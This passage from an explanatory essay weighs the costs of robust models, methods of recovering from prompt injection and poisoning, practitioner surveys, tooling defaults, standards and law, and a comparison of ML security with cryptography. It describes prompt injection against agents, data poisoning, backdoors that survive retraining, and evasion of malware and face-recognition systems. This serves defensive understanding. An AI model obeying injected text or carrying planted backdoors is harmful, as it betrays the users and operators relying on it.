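These are equal when z = p × A. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that adversarial training reduced accuracy by an average of 7.9 points. With such a loss, the robust model would be worth using only if a successful attack did about nine times as much harm as an ordinary error.

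The calculation favours the robust model by assuming it withstands every attack, which no real model does, and it leaves out the cost of training. But it also treats p as fixed. Attackers repeat what works, so a company that sees few attacks today may see many more once somebody finds a reliable one.

Ordinary controls are meant to keep p low. A company can require a verified account to query the model, or add handwritten rules that an attacker must also satisfy. It can retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, although attacks often transfer between similar models. It can also have people check a random sample of decisions. If they check 1,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of all decisions, provided the checkers would recognise one.

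Sometimes the best control is to replace the model. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition, and fraudulently obtained $77 million. The paper suggests that the office could have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys to prove their identity. This would have been easier than making the face recognition model more robust, and would have given more protection.

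The paper's advice on poisoning is more dated. It describes such attacks as unrealistic for most companies. That may be true of a company that labels its own data and signs each item, but not of a developer who trains on web pages that strangers can edit or buy.

Ordinary controls are also insufficient when the model's judgement is the safeguard. An antivirus program must decide whether a file is malicious, and attackers can buy a copy and study it for as long as they like. The paper therefore considers a robust model one of the few workable remedies for the attack on Cylance's product. The recruitment system has the same problem because its only output is a score, and the applicant wants a high one. The employer can have a person read the CVs that the model recommends, but this only helps if that person is willing to overrule it.

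The paper also recommends robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products, because attackers have more to gain from targeting them. It advises everyone else to include robustness in their long-term plans. As a company fixes the weaknesses that are easier to exploit, fooling the model may become the easiest attack left.

### Recovering from an attack

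The right response depends on whether the attacker changed the model. A prompt injection leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so restoring an earlier version doesn't undo the attack. The company should suspend the agent's access to tools, replace any passwords or keys it may have leaked, and use the log to find every action that depended on the malicious text. It also has to delete that text from the agent's memory and from any document collection the agent searches, or the attack may start again when the agent regains access to its tools.

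Poisoning changes the model, but an earlier version may be clean. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter every night and keeps each version. On 20 May its staff notice that one spam campaign is getting through, and trace the cause to false reports that 400 accounts began sending on 12 May. The provider can restore the filter from the night of 11 May within minutes. That filter has not learned from any honest reports since then, so it will miss some new spam. The provider then removes the 400 accounts' reports and retrains the old filter on the remaining reports. It should test the retrained filter on messages from the campaign before releasing it. If they still get through, the spammers probably have other, undiscovered accounts.

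Returning to an earlier model works only if the provider has kept its old models and knows which data went into each one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends signing training data, which gives the provider a known good state to return to. Restoring a clean version is also safer than training the poisoned one further, since backdoors can survive additional training. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer of a large language model may have no clean version, and may have to restrict the model's tools for months while training a new one.

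After an evasion attack, an earlier version of the model will probably have the same weakness. The company can block the known examples with an ordinary rule and send similar cases to human reviewers while it retrains the model. It then needs to attack the new version with fresh examples, because the attacker will do the same.

Review before release can prevent some of these incidents. Nobody at Microsoft approved what Tay learned before the chatbot used it in public, and the paper argues that checking the incoming data and each update would have been a small burden compared with the embarrassment.

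## Does machine learning security lag as web security once did?

The controls on the mail assistant are mostly ordinary software that a company could build today. People who compare machine learning with the early web expect many companies to wait to build them until attacks have cost a lot of money. They claim that builders do not know about the attacks, that common tools make it easy to build unsafe systems, and that systems spread before anyone deals with the flaw. They also claim that a general fix exists and that builders will adopt it once losses grow.

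### What builders know

For their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, although 22 were in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. One security analyst said that such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Three organisations said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Kumar and colleagues write in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, apparently counting those three government bodies. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

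Later surveys were larger. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowing about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. The true level of knowledge was probably lower, because they recruited through personal contacts and online communities, and some people declined because they knew too little about the subject. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks, although almost two thirds considered security important.

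Recent surveys of specialists are small. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about the attacks, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. With only 12 respondents and several statistical tests, these findings are weak evidence at most.

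The best recent figures come from DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% (about 7% of all businesses) had security practices or processes for managing its risks. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that a third of the same group had no plans to introduce any.

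These figures are weak evidence about poisoning or evasion in particular. A rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot might count as a security practice, and a business that was only considering AI had less reason to have one. More than half of the businesses interviewed had fewer than ten employees, and few of those probably train models. Many businesses also neglected other security risks. Only 47% of all businesses used two-factor authentication, and only 15% reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, which probably also supply their AI.

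The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that repeated the assessment periodically and 24% that did it only once. AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the respondents as 804 executives, academics and leaders from civil society and public-sector cybersecurity in 92 countries. They are much more likely than owners of small shops to work somewhere with a security department.

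Large organisations have probably become more aware since 2020, but nobody has asked a large random sample of model builders whether they know how poisoning and evasion work. Ignorance also explains less of the insecurity in machine learning than it did on the web, where a developer who learned about SQL injection could quickly fix the vulnerable query. The organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed were looking for guidance and had no comparable fix to apply. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, found that knowing about AI security made no difference to how much access outsiders had to a participant's models and data.

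### What the tools do by default

Many of the security analysts in the 2020 interviews assumed that machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were secure against manipulation because large companies had released them. Some organisations that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle attacks. A good web framework usually does prevent SQL injection, but machine learning libraries and services give model builders much less protection against attacks.

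| Task | Web framework | Machine learning tools |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stranger's input | Passes it to the database as a value | Let it influence the answer, because that is the model's job |
| Reject invalid input | Can check that a date is a date | Can check a picture's size and format, but not whether it is adversarial |
| Choose the safe option | Costs almost nothing | Adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computing and lowers accuracy |
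| Find a flaw | Code scanners can point to the line | Attack programs show that the model fails, but not which parameters to change |
| Repair a flaw | Change the query | Retrain the model and attack it again |

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes the same difficulties in a product with millions of users. The researchers, who had full access to the system, found that two basic practices of software security, checking for invalid inputs and patching flaws, were hard to apply to machine learning. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if the first model failed to stop an invalid input, the next one received data it was not designed to handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors.

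The same researchers noticed that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. They suggested that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. A software library could offer this limit as a default even while the problem of adversarial examples remains unsolved.

Default settings have improved most against attacks that use ordinary code. In 2025 PyTorch changed its standard loading function so that, by default, it no longer runs arbitrary code hidden in a model file. This stops malware in the file but not a backdoor in the model's parameters. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists ready-made products for language models, such as Azure Prompt Shields and Llama Guard 3, that inspect a model's inputs or outputs. They resemble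 a web application firewall more than a parameterised query, because they leave the design of the underlying system unchanged.

The claim about tools is therefore largely right, but the web's solution will be hard to copy. Frameworks spread parameterised queries easily because the safe query was as quick to write as the unsafe one and did the same job. A library that turned on adversarial training by default would make every user's model slower to train and less accurate, and many users would turn it off.

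### Adoption, losses and the case for spending little

Machine learning has spread faster than defences. About half of the 271 practitioners in the 2023 survey worked on models already in production, and 48.1% fine-tuned models from outside suppliers. But surveys have found few attacks. In the 2022 survey, 17.3% of participants said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five of them described attacks on machine learning. Three of the five were evasion, and the participants doubted that two of those were deliberate. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers hired to label data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the job. Other participants described data breaches, or intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

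The number may be low partly because outsiders often lack the access they need. In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of participants said outsiders could not reach their training data. A typical backdoor attack requires access to both training data and inputs, which only 4.7% allowed. Black-box evasion was possible in 34.6% of cases. These figures understate the risk of poisoning, because an attacker can also work through public data or a supplier's model.

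If attacks are rare and cheap, a company may be right to spend little on preventing them. Grosse and colleagues describe the decision as a comparison of costs. A defence is worth buying if

yearly cost of the defence < reduction in the yearly chance of a successful attack × loss from such an attack

Suppose a defence lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2% to 1%, and such an attack would cost £20,000. The defence is then worth at most £200 a year, which is less than a day of expert testing costs. Most companies' experience of computer crime in general gives them little reason to expect large losses. Among UK businesses that had noticed any breach or attack in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% put the cost at £4,000 or less. Most of these attacks were phishing, so the figures do not measure what an attack on a model would cost.

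Companies seem to spend more where they see more risk. In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more protective measures if they had already experienced an attack or expected one, while their size made no significant difference. Companies that weighed costs sensibly would behave this way, but so would companies that ignored the danger until something happened to them.

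The argument for low spending is weaker when other people bear the loss. A company that publishes a model with a hidden backdoor may lose nothing while exposing thousands of its customers to attack. If a dishonest applicant fools an employer's recruitment system, the employer may never notice, and the honest applicant who missed the interview will not know either. Surveys count only the attacks that somebody noticed, so they can miss planted errors and backdoors that leave no visible sign.

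A short record of losses doesn't show that a technology is safe, either. In 2000, an accountant could have made the same case against spending money on defenses against SQL injection, about ten years before the attacks peaked. However, the web comparison is less convincing for poisoning and evasion. Researchers have been publishing attacks on spam filters since 2004. In the 22 years since, attackers have continually targeted spam filters and malware detectors, but machine learning in general has not seen a wave of break-ins comparable to the one on the web. This could still change, because companies now give models far more power than they did in 2004.

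Prompt injection fits the web's history better. It got its name only in 2022, but *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* reports that Microsoft's security response centre already considers the indirect form one of the most common techniques in real incidents. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC fears prompt injection could cause more breaches than SQL injection did at its height.

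Companies have acted on security before, once losses mounted. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software because of an error in a single line of code. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while its programmers and security experts fixed known flaws. The Security Development Lifecycle grew out of this work. Kumar and colleagues cite a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and a 91% fall from the 2000 version to the 2005 version of Microsoft's database, SQL Server. But Microsoft's programmers knew how to fix a faulty line of code once they had found it, and mounting losses would not have been enough if nobody had invented a fix.

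### Why a general repair is harder to find

A parameterised query gives complete protection because programmers can state exactly what it must do. Let Q(v) be the command that the database runs when a visitor enters the text v. The requirement is

structure of Q(v) = structure of Q(w), for all texts v and w

SQL has a formal grammar, so "structure" has an exact meaning, and the rule covers any text a visitor could type. A programmer can check the code against the rule without guessing what attackers will try.

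For a model that recognises cats, the corresponding requirement would be

f(x) = "cat" exactly when x shows a cat, for every picture x

where f(x) is the model's answer. The first half is precise, but nobody can write a formula for "x shows a cat". The examples that developers use instead leave most possible pictures undecided.

Researchers therefore use a substitute rule, that small changes to a picture should not alter the model's answer. This rule cannot hold for every picture. The numbers in a picture run from 0 to 255, so 32 successive changes of up to 8 in each number can turn any picture of a cat into any picture of a dog. If none of these changes may alter the answer, the model has to call the dog a cat and, by the same argument, give every picture the same label. Evans (2018) states in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* that every model with boundaries has adversarial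 examples.

The rule makes sense only for pictures that clearly show one thing, and nobody can define that set exactly either. A developer can still require that the model's answer stay the same under small changes to each picture in a particular test set. Randomised smoothing can certify this, but the certificate doesn't cover pictures outside the test set.

Malware is a middle case. Evans pointed out that a tester can judge a changed file by what it does, however different it looks from the original. Evans's group made random changes to malicious PDF files and opened each new version in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on an isolated computer to see whether it still behaved maliciously. Inserting one piece was enough to get 162 of 500 files past a detector. The group could check whether a changed file was still malicious by running it, but the detector classified files without running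 them, so it could not use this test.

Programmers can prove that ordinary software meets an exact requirement, although the work can be very slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Such a proof needs an exact property, such as "never reads memory outside this block". The same method could prove that the software around a model follows its rules. For CaMeL's interpreter, "never send a file marked private to an address from an untrusted message" is precise enough to prove. Nobody can prove in this way that a model "recognises cats correctly", because that property has no exact definition. Verification could therefore make the software around models much more secure without making the models harder to fool.

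There is no general way to stop attackers from manipulating a model's outputs, although there are good partial ways to limit the actions it can take. Poisoning is no easier to rule out. An ideal training program would produce the same model with or without the poisoned items, but it would have to identify those items first.

### What standards and law require

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues listed the lack of a shared catalogue of attacks among the gaps. They proposed extending MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques hackers use. MITRE now maintains a separate catalogue for AI, ATLAS, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) names both ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy as practical frameworks. A security team can use them to check whether its threat model omits a known kind of attack.

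OWASP publishes a top ten list of security risks for websites and another for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition of the language model list puts prompt injection first, supply chain weaknesses third, and data and model poisoning fourth. It has no category for fooling an image classifier, which is outside its subject. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched each risk on the language model list with the nearest weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue of software flaws. They linked prompt injection to SQL injection and cross-site scripting, among others, and to a newer entry written for language models.

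For poisoning, they chose two flaws in which a program fails to check that data are authentic or correctly signed. These flaws fit the case of a picture that somebody swapped after the publisher listed it, but not that of a false web page written by its real owner, which would pass every authenticity check. Misinformation had no matching software flaw.

The lists are advice, and so are most technical standards. The most detailed standard for securing AI is TS 104 223, which ETSI, a European standards organisation, published in 2025 and has since reissued as the European standard EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers should assess threats such as poisoning, protect their data and models, test systems before release and monitor them afterwards. If they train on public data, they should record where it came from and when they collected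 it, so that if someone later reports that the data was poisoned, they can check whether their copy was affected. The standard is voluntary unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding and requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It names data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

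Regulators face the same problem as engineers. An auditor can read a website's code to see whether it uses parameterised queries, but no comparable check shows that a model is robust enough. So a company will probably have to show its threat model, the attacks it tried and their results, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Poor tests looked convincing in many published papers, and they could also mislead an auditor who doesn't know how to design an adaptive attack.

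### The comparison with cryptography

Schneier, who compared machine learning with the cryptography of the 1990s, predicted in 2020 that the science would settle down, as it had in cryptography. He also predicted that most attackers would ignore the model and break into the software around it, just as they usually get around encryption instead of breaking it. For example, an intruder could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun" in the system's files instead of disguising a turtle so that the model takes it for a gun.

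The second prediction agrees with the 2022 survey, where many incidents were ordinary breaches. It fits language models less well, because a stranger can attack a mail assistant by sending it an email, which takes less skill than breaking into the company's servers. Schneier partly foresaw this, writing that attacking a model can be safer for the attacker than hacking a network because the attack uses the system as intended.

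Carlini doubted that the science was as far along as Schneier's comparison suggests. In slides from about 2021, Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, asked whether the field was like cryptography in the 1990s and concluded that it was "crypto pre-Shannon". In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published an exact definition of a perfectly secret cipher:

P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)

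This definition means that someone who intercepts the coded text learns nothing new about the message. Later cryptographers weakened it to cover only attackers with limited computing power, but they could still define their goal precisely. Machine learning has no similarly precise definition of what it means to recognise a picture. Carlini's slides compare altered pictures at the same L2 distance from the original, but that distance does not measure whether a person would still see the same thing.

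Carlini also pointed out that researchers were learning less from each failure than cryptographers had. An early attack on a new kind of defence needed a new idea, but later attacks could reuse old ones. Carlini and three colleagues broke all 13 defences they chose from those published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2020, and a reviewer complained that the attacks were not new. Better testing can prevent such failures, but researchers will still lack a definition.

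Evans suggested a less flattering comparison, to alchemy. Alchemists had a testable goal, an established theory and careful laboratory methods. Their theory was wrong and they never made gold, but their work led to modern chemistry.

Evans also compared what chance of a successful attack specialists in each field consider acceptable. Carlini's slides add the chance at which those specialists would call a system broken.

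| Field | Acceptable chance of a successful attack | Broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³², about 1 in 4 billion | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, or 1 in 2 | 2⁰, or every time |

If each attempt has a 2⁻³² probability of success, an attacker who makes a million independent attempts has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of succeeding at least once. If the probability is 2⁻²⁰, that chance is 61%, which is why a specialist would consider such a system broken.

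The table is partly a joke, and its rows do not measure quite the same thing. The figure for cryptography is roughly the chance of guessing a 128-bit key, and it holds only if nobody finds a mathematical shortcut. The figure for machine learning is how often known attacks succeed in tests, so a better attack could raise it.

Machine learning security has also improved since 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of attacked images, or 2⁻². In the July 2026 tests of prompt injection, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, or about 2⁻⁵. Specialists would call an ordinary computer system broken if attacks succeeded at a rate of about 2⁻²⁰, which is 15 halvings lower. A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection against many attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest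 with 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 language models, in 44 realistic settings. Attacks from the contest achieved a policy violation rate of 100%.
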